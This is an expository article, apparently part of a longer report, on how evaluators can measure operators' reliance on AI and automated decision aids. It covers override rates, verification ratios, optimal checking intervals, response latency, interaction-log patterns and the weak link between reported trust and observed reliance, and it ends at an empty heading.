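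Experimenters usually have to make the AI wrong more often than it would be in use, or they would collect too few errors to measure. The AI in the hotel-review study was right 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews shown to participants so that it was wrong on half of them. Nearly all the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also used lay participants. The experiments are good evidence that acceptance and appropriate reliance can diverge, but the exact values they measured may not apply to trained operators using a mostly accurate aid.

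### What field logs lack

Operational logs rarely record what an operator thought before seeing the AI's output. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real workflows, people don't make their own judgment before the AI becomes involved. For example, a target-recognition aid may label an image as soon as it appears, so the aid could have influenced any opinion the operator forms.

Ground truth is often missing as well. Evaluators on a test range know which vehicles were decoys, but in the field they may not learn what an object was until weeks later, if ever. The information they do get can also be biased. If a unit investigates only the contacts that operators accepted as hostile, it will discover some wrong acceptances but almost none of the wrong dismissals, and its operators will look too trusting even if their main fault is rejecting correct alerts.

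When ground truth is unavailable, evaluators can ask experts to review a sample of decisions. Hospitals have done this with drug alerts for years, and the results show that an override rate means little without such a review.

### Overridden drug alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or an unsuitable dose. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review of earlier studies by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

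Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts for *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014). Clinicians had overridden 52.6% of them, and reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate. The average concealed a striking contrast between types of alert:

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
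| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

The reviews suggest that a hospital should show fewer allergy alerts but find out why doctors dismiss warnings about kidney function. If the hospital had looked only at override rates, it might have concluded that both alerts were equally poor. A military evaluator who pools overrides from several functions of an aid could make the same mistake.

Expert reviewers may disagree or may judge a decision by information the doctor did not have. Still, Wong and colleagues (2018) provide some support for expert review in a study of 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care. Reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from drugs followed 2.7 of every 100 appropriate overrides, compared with 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate ones.

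Repetition also affects the acceptance rate. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied primary care clinicians who received drug alerts and reminders about patients' care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in a patient's visit, and another 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones. This may be fatigue, but a clinician who has already rejected a reminder for a good reason has no need to reconsider it at every visit.

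Repeated alerts about the same object also inflate the count. If an aid flags one fishing boat 10 times and the operator dismisses it each time, the log records 10 overrides, but the operator may have made only one judgment. Evaluators can report the rate per object as well as per alert, and separately report how operators responded to the first alert about each object.

### Recording a first judgment

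The most direct way to supply the missing information is to hide the recommendation until the operator has entered her own answer. Evaluators can then calculate the switch fraction immediately, and both relative measures once they know the correct answers.

However, asking the operator for a first guess before she sees the advice changes the task. It takes time, which may rule it out when a missile is approaching. It also makes her study the data first, which she might not otherwise do. Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that people may anchor on their first guess, sticking to it because they have committed themselves. The procedure could therefore make operators look more independent than they are in ordinary use.

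In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found signs of such an effect when they reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first. Those who predicted first relied on the AI at closer to the ideal rate but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

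A test team can limit the disruption by asking for first judgments on a random tenth of recommendations. It can then compare final acceptance on those recommendations with acceptance on the rest. If the rates differ, asking for a first judgment has changed how operators use the aid. However, 1,000 recommendations from a 90% accurate aid would yield only 100 first judgments, about 10 of them on the aid's mistakes.

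### Withholding advice at random

Evaluators can also estimate the aid's influence without asking operators to answer twice. The aid produces a recommendation for every case, but the interface hides some of these recommendations at random. The log keeps the hidden ones, so evaluators can compare how often operators' decisions match the aid's recommendations with and without seeing them.

In the three-operator example, A and B would match about 80% of hidden recommendations and 90% of visible ones, so seeing the advice raises their agreement by a net 10 percentage points. C would match about 90% in both conditions, which shows that her high acceptance rate is not due to the aid. If ground truth is available, the same trial also distinguishes A from B, because seeing the advice raises A's accuracy from 90% to 100% and lowers B's from 90% to 80%.

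The trial measures the aid's average effect, so it cannot show which individual decisions the aid changed. It also needs many cases. With 100 visible and 100 hidden recommendations, the margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 10 points either way. With 400 of each, it is about five. Few commanders would agree to hide warnings during real operations, so exercises and replays of recorded sensor data are more suitable settings. Operators who know that the aid may withhold recommendations may also pay closer attention, which would make them appear less dependent than colleagues who always expect its help.

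### Following an aid too often, or in the wrong cases

The relative measures score each decision by its outcome, which can be unfair to the operator. Suppose she drops her own answer for a recommendation that, given everything she could know, had a 95% chance of being right. If the recommendation proves wrong, her decision counts as overreliance, even though it was the sensible choice.

Guo and colleagues instead compare the operator with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own, which is the quantity that the switch fraction estimates. They then compare four scores:

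- The baseline is the better result of always following the AI or always following the person's first judgment.
- The benchmark is the result of an ideal decision-maker who, in each case, picks whichever answer is more likely to be right.
- The constrained benchmark is the best result possible for an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as the real person did.
- The observed score is what the person achieved.

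The shortfall from the benchmark then splits into two parts:

- Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)
- Discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − observed score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the imagery in the three-operator example always contains enough information to settle a disagreement. The baseline is 90 and the benchmark is 100. Operator B switches in half her disagreements, which is the ideal share, so the constrained benchmark is also 100 and her reliance loss is zero. Her discrimination loss is (100 − 80) / 10 = 2, or twice what she could have gained by combining her judgment with the AI's. If B had never switched, she would have scored 90, with a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss.

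An operator who never switches may need to learn how accurate the aid is, but that would not help B, who needs to learn which kinds of vehicle the aid gets wrong. Evaluators can also give more serious errors more weight in the scores. For example, labelling a friendly aircraft as hostile could carry a larger penalty than labelling a lorry as a launcher.

Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyze a well-known experiment in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations caused overreliance. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a different experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even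 an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgments. Evaluators who find that operators don't improve on an aid's performance should therefore check how much improvement was possible.

Evaluators using the framework still need the person's own judgment in each case, and the benchmark is difficult to estimate. When every case is different, as with most battlefield imagery, they cannot observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. Treating each known outcome as if it had been predictable makes the benchmark too high, and grouping similar cases makes it too low. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating both estimates and using them as upper and lower bounds. Their method also assumes that the person chooses between their own answer and the AI's, so it does not fit an operator who has one route in mind, is offered another and draws a third.

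### Measuring reliance when there is nothing to accept or reject

Acceptance rates suit aids that issue separate recommendations better than chatbots and AI agents, because an operator using a chatbot or agent may ask for a summary, question part of it, and use two sentences in a report. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) notes that acceptance is harder to calculate when programmers get code through a chat window than when the tool offers it line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that output from a large language model can also be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Evaluators may therefore have no single right answer to compare it with.

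Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure the share of the work that a person hands over. Software records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots and divides them into steps. For each step in which the person used AI, a simulation writes out the steps that an average user would have needed without it. If the observed work has *n* steps and the simulated work without AI has *m*, then:

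Offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

Suppose an analyst completes a report in six steps and uses AI in two of them. If each of those two would have taken three steps by hand, the report would have needed 10 steps without AI, and the score is (10 − 6) / 10 = 0.4.

The result depends on whether the imagined steps are realistic. Human judges rated more than 85% of a sample of these steps as plausible. The score fell, as it should, when the researchers removed AI-assisted steps from the records, and it stayed stable when they rephrased steps or used a different model for the simulation.

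In a further test, 40 freelance developers built web applications with AI tools of their choice. Twenty had one hour and twenty had four, on the assumption that people rely more on tools when time is short. The average offloading score was significantly higher in the one-hour group (0.45) than in the four-hour group (0.31). Developers in the one-hour group also kept a larger share of the AI-written code, 15% compared with 5%. This difference was large but not significant, because the share varied too much between people for groups of this size, so the simpler measure may still be useful. Self-reported mental effort was almost the same in both groups.

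A high score does not prove overreliance. Developers with higher scores generally understood their finished code less well, but some with fairly high scores understood it well because they had used the AI to learn about an unfamiliar task. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore pair the score with a measure of whatever the evaluator wants to protect, which in this case is the developer's understanding of the code.

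For military staff work, the evaluator would have to replace the average computer user in the simulation with someone who knows the job. An experienced intelligence analyst might write in one step what would take a novice five, so the same use of AI would save the analyst far less work. The score also counts every step equally, whether the step is copying a grid reference or deciding which of two conflicting reports to believe.

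## What do checking, response time and viewing of raw data show?

Acceptance and override rates use only the operator's decisions. A log can also record which sources she opened before each decision, how long she kept them open and how quickly she decided. These process measures help to explain the record of the operator who accepted 96 of 100 labels. She probably checked the aid's work if she opened the imagery for nearly every label, but mostly did not if she opened it for only five. Evaluators can calculate process measures without asking for a first judgment and mostly without ground truth, so the measures are practical in the field.

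### Verification ratios

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology developed a way to score checking. They work out in advance which pieces of information a person needs to confirm a particular output, and then count how many of these the person opened before deciding:

Verification ratio = needed checks the operator made / all checks needed to confirm the output

Suppose that confirming a missile-launcher label requires checking the thermal image, the vehicle's recent movements and the list of friendly units nearby. An operator who opens two of these three before accepting the label has a ratio of 0.67, and one who opens none has a ratio of 0.

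*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used this ratio in a laboratory experiment with 23 engineering students. Each student supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system while doing two smaller tasks. When something broke, an aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for handling it. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they had to click to see each reading, which then stayed visible for only 10 seconds. The click log was therefore a nearly complete record of what they had viewed.

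The aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly, and students checked an average of 60% of the relevant readings for those faults. The aid misdiagnosed the last of the 14 faults, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis. Those who caught the error had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. Only about six students caught the error, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

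The ratio depends on which checks count as needed. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested 56 students, 42 of whom had an aid, on a newer version of the simulation. They calculated one ratio for all relevant readings (any that could help to test the diagnosis) and another for the necessary ones (the smallest set that would settle it). Over three 40-minute blocks, the students checked fewer and fewer of the relevant readings but kept checking about 94% of the necessary ones. An evaluator who used only the first ratio would have reported growing complacency. Manzey and colleagues concluded that the students had learned which readings they could safely skip.

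Students also checked less completely when checking took more effort. They made 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, which required two readings, and 91% for the hardest, which also required them to adjust the system and watch the result. A unit's ratio can therefore fall because its cases have become harder to check, even if its operators are as careful as before. Evaluators can avoid mistaking such a fall for carelessness by comparing cases that need the same number of checks.

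### Checking without noticing

An operator with a high verification ratio can still miss an error. When the aid in the 2012 experiment gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it, and 11 of those 18 had made every necessary check. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly, so it was not too difficult. The ratio did not distinguish students who caught the error from those who missed it, perhaps because nearly all had checked almost everything.

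Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students to find out why people follow wrong advice after checking it. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what these had shown. The answers could separate three kinds of mistake:

- The student had not made all the necessary checks.
- The student had opened every necessary reading but could not report what the readings showed.
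- The student could report that the readings contradicted the aid, but had followed it anyway.

The results suggested that all three can lead people to follow wrong advice. Of these, a click log can identify only the incomplete checks. A test team could use the same method in a simulator by planting a wrong label, pausing the mission after the operator responds, and asking what she saw. The pause would reveal to the operator that something unusual had happened, so the team would have to limit it to once or twice per operator or also pause after some correct labels.

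Logs can also make operators look less careful than they are. An operator who asks a crewmate about a contact, listens to the radio or glances at a sensor feed that is always on screen has checked the label without clicking anything. A test team could copy the Berlin design and show the raw data only on request, but the extra click may discourage checking, so the ratio from such a trial may be lower than it would be with the operators' usual display.

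### Checks during silence

An operator may also check the raw data when the aid has raised no alert. How often she does so shows how much she relies on the absence of an alert. The verification ratio omits these checks because there is no output to confirm.

Bahner and colleagues counted how many readings students opened per minute in the two minutes before each fault. About half the students had trained with an aid that missed two of 10 faults. The others had trained with a perfect aid, although the researchers had warned them that it could fail. In the test, students who had experienced misses in training opened 19 readings per minute while the aid was silent, and the others opened 14. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the students who had experienced misses in training failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 80% of the others.

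The training did not change how thoroughly students verified the aid's diagnoses or how often they followed a wrong one. Students who had seen misses seem to have become wary of the alarm but not of the diagnoses. A single count of "checks per hour" would not show this difference, so evaluators can instead report a verification ratio for the aid's outputs and a separate rate of checking during periods without an alert.

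### How much checking is enough?

In 2000, the engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to studies that inferred complacency from infrequent checking or from missed faults. They argued that researchers must first work out the best rate of checking, and can call an operator complacent only if she checks less often than that.

A simplified example shows how to find the best rate of checking. Suppose that an operator loses one point for each check, because it interrupts her other work. The aid misses a fault every 200 minutes on average, and she loses four points for each minute that a fault goes unnoticed. If she checks at regular intervals, a missed fault will go unnoticed for half an interval on average.

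| Time between checks | Cost of checking, per hour | Cost of unnoticed faults, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 20 minutes | 3 | 12 | 15 |

Checking every 10 minutes is best, and checking every five minutes is as wasteful as checking every 20. The general formula for this example is:

Best interval = √(2 × cost of a check × average time between misses / cost per minute of delay)

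If the aid missed a fault only once every 800 minutes, the best interval between checks would be 20 minutes. An operator who checks every 20 minutes is therefore complacent with an aid that misses faults more often, but not with this one.

An operator who checks at the best rate will still miss some faults. If the best rate is one check every 10 minutes and a fault corrects itself after three minutes, she has a 30% chance of seeing it. A test team that planted such faults and counted her misses would wrongly conclude that she was neglecting the aid.

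*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004) applied a cost model to earlier data from a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. When the automation's reliability was constant and high, people divided their attention less efficiently than the model's ideal. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they had grown complacent. The best strategy in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the example above it depends on how often the aid misses a fault. The benchmark therefore depends on how the analyst represents the task and its costs.

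In military tasks, it is especially hard to decide how much worse a missed event is than an interruption, because an unnoticed missile may matter thousands of times more. Evaluators can calculate the best checking interval under several plausible weightings. If an operator checks less often than any of these intervals would require, they have good grounds for calling her complacent. If her checking rate falls between them, the verdict depends on which weighting is right, and that is a value judgment that can't be made from log data alone.

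The test also has to give operators other work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. An operator whose only task in a trial is to monitor the aid may check it much more often than they would on a busy watch.

### Gaze and open windows

Dwell time can mean how long an operator looks at a source of information or how long she keeps it open. Most software can record when a window opens and closes, but the time between includes any periods when she is talking on the radio or looking at another screen. A sensor feed left open for an eight-hour shift has a logged dwell time of eight hours, even if she never looks at it.

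An eye tracker comes closer to measuring what the operator takes in, because it records where her eyes point. But people can look at something without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight system's mode but still made a mistake about the mode.

In the Berlin simulation, readings disappeared after 10 seconds, so researchers could use the click log to estimate how long students spent on each one. While the aid was right, the students who caught its wrong diagnosis and those who followed it spent about the same time per reading. When it was wrong, those who caught the error spent longer on each reading, while the others kept to their usual pace. The verification ratio had not distinguished the two groups.

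An operator's average dwell time may therefore be less informative than how much it changes when the aid makes a mistake. Operators probably took the extra time partly because they had noticed the contradiction, since a person who sees that two sources disagree has more to think about. Telling operators to spend longer on every reading might not help them catch more errors.

The meaning of an operator's gaze also depends on what she is looking at. If she looks at raw sensor data, she may be checking the aid or doing the task herself. If she looks at the aid's panel, she may be supervising it closely or reading its advice to follow it. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust across manual* (2025) found that drivers with higher trust looked at in-vehicle displays sooner, more often and for longer. An evaluator who took all looking as a sign of distrust would have ranked these drivers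 in the wrong order. Evaluators can reduce this confusion by dividing the screen into areas before the trial and reporting time spent looking at the aid's advice separately from time spent looking at the raw data.

### Do people who trust an aid look at it less?

Researchers often assume that closer monitoring indicates lower trust. Patton's review found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring in studies that recorded eye movements, so people who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less. By this estimate, trust accounted for about 10% of the variation in monitoring.

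The estimate is fragile because it averages three correlations from only two groups of people. One group of 35 provided two of them, −0.25 for dispositional trust and −0.27 for situational trust. The third, −0.41, came from a group of six, which is so small that the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.9 and +0.6.

In a further study of 45 people, by contrast, participants with higher trust clicked more often to see more information before they accepted or rejected the automation's advice (a correlation of +0.35). Patton treats this as a different kind of behaviour, because opening and interpreting new information takes more effort than a glance. Including this study weakens the average correlation to −0.14.

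The difference in effort does not explain why the sign reversed. Perhaps people who opened the extra information trusted the aid more because they found that the information supported its advice. Or people who took the task more seriously may have read more and formed a better opinion of the aid. Military evaluators' logs usually contain clicks but no eye movements. A single study cannot settle the matter, but its result means that evaluators cannot assume an operator who often opens the source data distrusts the aid.

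The link may also depend on which part of trust the questionnaire measures. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three experiments in which people monitored an automated task. Participants rated their trust in the automation's performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it to do). Those who trusted its performance more looked at the automated task less. Trust in its process or purpose showed no such relation. This makes sense if people watch automation mainly to catch its mistakes. An operator who seriously doubts an aid's purpose may therefore watch it no more closely than one who has no such doubts.

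Looking time, like acceptance, is a poor proxy for trust when workload changes. Patton describes two experiments in which people spent less time looking at the automated task when they were busier. Their trust fell in the experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues, but neither trust nor reliance changed in the one by Zhang and Yang.

### How to interpret a fast acceptance

Response latency is the time from a recommendation's appearance to the operator's decision. Critics of military targeting systems have pointed to short approval times, which have several possible explanations. If an operator accepts a label in two seconds, she may be highly skilled, the image may be clear, dozens of other labels may be waiting, or she may not have looked at the evidence. Evaluators can test these explanations with different comparisons.

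| Explanation | Comparison | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Similar cases without the aid | She is also fast and accurate on her own |
| Easy case | Clear and unclear images | She takes longer over unclear ones |
| Time pressure | Long and short queues | She takes longer when little is waiting |
| No scrutiny | Correct and planted wrong labels | She takes the same time over both and accepts both |

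More than one explanation can be true at once. An operator may hurry because the queue is long, and so skip the evidence. The comparisons can also mislead if the cases differ in other ways, for example if queues are longest at night, when the images are least clear.

The 2012 Berlin experiment illustrates how practice can make people faster. Students worked without an aid in the first and last blocks. Those who had used one in between diagnosed faults faster in the last block than in the first, with no significant change in accuracy. An evaluator who saw only the shorter times might have suspected carelessness.

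Evaluators can also work out the minimum time needed for the necessary checks. If nobody can open and read a thermal image in less than four seconds, an operator who accepts a label in two has not checked it against the image. A longer response time does not show that the operator checked the label, because an operator who takes 20 seconds may have spent 18 of them answering the radio.

Faster acceptance does not necessarily lead to more errors. Each student in the 2012 experiment had one of three aids that gave the same diagnoses. One aid could also carry out the whole repair once the student confirmed its plan. Students with this aid ordered the correct repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 or 29 seconds for the others, partly because they skipped some of the laborious checks on the hardest faults. But 36% of them followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 43% and 50% in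 the other two groups. These differences were not significant, with only 14 students per group. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the faster group was more easily misled, but it cannot rule this out.

Latency also depends on when the clock starts and stops. If a recommendation appears while the operator is busy elsewhere, the total includes the time she takes to notice it. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, students had to click to acknowledge each alarm, which lets an analyst separate the time to notice from the time to decide. Overrides may need extra steps, such as choosing the correct label from a menu, and so take longer even if the operator gave them no more thought. Stopping the clock at her first action makes acceptances and overrides easier to compare.

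Some aids act automatically unless the operator stops them within a fixed time. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study of such an aid, in which participants could not speed up the repair by confirming it. The time between recommendation and action is then the length of the countdown, so it doesn't measure anything about the operator.

A single interruption can also distort an operator's mean response time. If she accepts nine labels in two seconds each and leaves a tenth open for 10 minutes, her mean is about 62 seconds. Her median, the middle value when the times are put in order, is two seconds, which describes her usual behaviour much better.

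### Mouse, scroll and copy-paste patterns

Researchers have also begun looking for signs of overreliance on chatbots in ordinary mouse and keyboard use. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded 77 people recruited from two universities as they worked with a chatbot. The participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and defend it when challenged.

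For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of the planted errors that remained in a person's final answer. For the ranking task, it compared the person's performance with and without the chatbot. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, window switches and pauses longer than three seconds. Liu and colleagues divided the records into sequences of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar ones, and looked for groups with unusually high or low overreliance scores.

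They found five patterns:

- In trip planning, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the pasted text.
- In the summary and trip tasks, some people with low overreliance began by reading the task page before they turned to the chatbot.
- In the ranking task, people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot for each item. Those with low overreliance read its answer once and then completed the ranking on their own.
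- In the summary task, people with high overreliance scrolled quickly and pasted long passages near the end, while those with low overreliance made small edits in specific places.
- In the ranking task, some people with high overreliance paused for a long time before asking the chatbot, and then adopted its answer.

The last pattern, which came from only nine people, shows why a slow decision does not prove careful checking. An evaluator who used only response time would probably have counted these people among the more sceptical users.

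The patterns are worth testing further, but none of them appeared in all three tasks, so a test team could not assume that they apply to writing an intelligence summary. The link between overreliance and copying and pasting comes partly from how overreliance was measured, since a person who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its planted errors into the final answer. The analysis gave each short window the person's score for the entire task, so it cannot show that the person was relying too heavily on the chatbot during that window.

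The method for choosing patterns was also fairly lenient. Liu and colleagues began with 154 groups of similar sequences and kept the 54 that gave consistent results across two sets of the data. One of the two criteria required that overreliance scores not differ significantly between the sets, which is easy to satisfy when a group has few members. Eighteen of the 54 groups had clearly high or low overreliance. Evaluators who want to use such patterns as warnings would need to test them on new operators doing the same task and count how often the warnings are false.

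### What the log has to record

Evaluators cannot calculate most of these measures from a log that contains only recommendations and decisions. They have to agree before the trial on which events to log, because they cannot reconstruct unrecorded clicks afterwards.

| Measure | What the log has to contain |
|---|---|
| Verification ratio | Each source the operator opens, when she opens it and which object it concerns; the time of each output and decision |
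| Checks without an alert | Each source she opens while the aid is silent; the aid's status at every moment |
| Dwell time | When each source opens, closes or disappears behind another window; eye position and screen layout if there is an eye tracker |
| Response latency | When each recommendation appears; when she acknowledges it, first acts and decides; the length of the queue; any countdown |
| Mouse and keyboard patterns | Copying, pasting, editing, scrolling, window switches and pauses; the source and length of pasted text |

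The verification ratio also requires experts on the task to list the necessary checks for each type of output. For planted errors, evaluators need a separate record of which outputs were wrong and which evidence contradicted them.

All these events need timestamps from a common clock. If the aid and the sensor viewer run on separate computers whose clocks differ by three seconds, an image that the operator opened two seconds before accepting a label may appear in the combined log one second after it. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that the operator accepted the label without checking the image first.

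## How closely does reported trust match observed reliance?

Most experiments that measure both trust ratings and reliance find only a weak correlation between them across people. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed this work in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and called the average correlation "quite low". The average of 0.15 given earlier comes from the version of the review in Patton's dissertation.

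Patton lists 25 correlations from 10 papers, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. Eight are negative, so in those comparisons people who reported more trust tended to rely on the automation slightly less. The average correlation is 0.15, or 0.16 when larger groups are given more weight.

Suppose an evaluator uses a trust questionnaire to identify which operators rely on an aid more than average. She would classify half of them correctly by guessing. If both measures follow a bell curve, she would classify about 55% correctly with a correlation of 0.15 between questionnaire scores and reliance, and about 66% with a correlation of 0.48.

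The average is less precise than one from 25 independent results, because several papers contributed more than one correlation from what appear to be the same people. Five of the 25 come from one article by Chien and colleagues. Patton also notes that one paper reported a significant correlation but gave no figure for a non-significant one, which may make the average slightly too high. The correlations also vary by behaviour, averaging 0.21 for non-alert reliance (nine correlations), 0.13 for alert compliance (ten) and 0.07 for choosing to use the automation (six).

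Evidence from medicine is similar. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with about 224 dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in reliance on AI advice (a correlation of about 0.24). Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to adopt its correct advice, but less likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. The paper reports that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation in these two outcomes, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The larger figures seem to be correlations mislabelled as shares of variation.

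An overall trust score may also dilute the part of trust that matters most for behaviour. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with conversational AI, found that trust in the AI's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted reliance, and its effect was small. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) provide rare evidence from people at work in *Understanding Is Key*. They observed experienced British railway signallers, who could force or block the decisions of an automated system that set routes for trains. Signallers who intervened more often scored differently on some parts of a trust questionnaire from those who intervened less. Understanding of the automation was the strongest part of trust, whereas laboratory studies usually find that the automation's reliability and competence matter most.

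### A strong correlation from six people

The highest correlation in Patton's list, 0.71, comes from an influential early experiment. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) asked operators to run a simulated pasteurisation plant under automatic or manual control. They reported a "high positive correlation" between trust and use. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and controlled the plant manually when they distrusted it. If this held generally, evaluators could infer trust directly from interaction logs.

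But Patton's list shows that this result came from only six people, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to almost 1. Another correlation from the same paper, also based on six people, was −0.16. The next-highest correlations in the list are both 0.47, from groups of 23 and 26.

FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat *Trust in automation. Part II* and classifies it as failed. In that attempt, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant and tested 12 male students. The best predictor of their trust was how dependable the machine seemed. This result contradicted Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops, and the disagreement was mainly about that rather than whether trust predicts use. The small sample is therefore a better reason than the failed replication to doubt the 0.71.

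### When the automation becomes more reliable

Trust and reliance can both rise when a system improves, even if they are almost unrelated across operators. If a better aid raises every operator's trust score by 20 points and acceptance rate by 10 points, the operators' ranking on each measure stays the same. Those who trust the aid most may still not be the ones who accept the most recommendations.

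Patton and Wickens looked separately at experiments that varied the automation's reliability, and found that higher reliability increased trust ratings about twice as much as dependence. Suppose raising an aid's reliability from 70% to 90% raises average trust from 50 to 70 on a 100-point scale. At that ratio, an acceptance rate of 60% would rise only to 70%. A test team that relied on the questionnaire would overestimate how much the operators had changed their behaviour. The exact ratio depends on how researchers convert ratings and behaviour to a common scale, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

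People sometimes notice that an adviser is poor but follow it anyway. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. When participants received no feedback on their answers, their ratings still partly reflected the quality of the advice, but their reliance did not at all. The interaction log alone would not have shown that these participants had noticed the poor advice.

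### Army aviators and optional automation

In a US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested whether questionnaires predict how trained aviators use automation. They recruited 17 Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator handled four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and dealing with communications. The aviators completed four trials of about five minutes each and could switch on automation for any task. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

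Before the trials, a six-item questionnaire measured each aviator's general tendency to trust automation, or trait trust. After each trial, the aviators completed the 12-item Jian checklist, which measured their trust in this particular automation, or state trust. The simulator logged three kinds of behaviour:

- Delegation: the aviator switched on the automation without a prompt.
- Compliance: the aviator switched it on after a prompt, which appeared when performance on a task fell too low.
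- Engagement time: how long the automation was on (Ranes and colleagues call this "reliance").

Trait trust predicted state trust. Each extra point on the first questionnaire went with about 1.4 more points on the checklist (p = 0.047). A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real link, and researchers usually call values below 0.05 significant. By this standard, neither kind of trust predicted any of the three behaviours:

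| Behaviour | Trait trust | State trust |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | p = 0.74 | p = 0.99 |
| Compliance | p = 0.72 | p = 0.39 |
| Engagement time | p > 0.48 | p > 0.48 |

The task and the workload were better predictors. Aviators delegated resource management in 87% of trials and tracking in 75%, but communications in only 37% and system monitoring in 35%. They were more likely to comply with a prompt when they reported a higher workload. The automation's reliability did not significantly affect how much they used it. Aviators who used the automation more scored better, but did not report a lower workload.

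Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone predict automation use poorly, and they call for trust measures that "capture behavior rather than belief". Their data support the conclusion, but in the recommendation they treat use as a form of trust. If trust is an attitude, a questionnaire can measure it accurately and still fail to predict use.

The sample was also too small to rule out a useful link. With 17 people, even if the observed correlation had been zero, the true one could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.48 to 0.48. A study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.48 about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.48 would require about 32 people. For a correlation of 0.15, it would require about 350, which is more operators than most military trials have access to.

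The aviators differed considerably in their state trust, so uniform attitudes alone do not explain the lack of a link. The study was less suited to testing whether an aviator uses automation more when her own trust rises. The trials were short, and if aviators barely noticed the difference between 70% and 90% reliability, their trust would probably have changed little from one trial to the next.

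### Recommendations in an F-16 simulator

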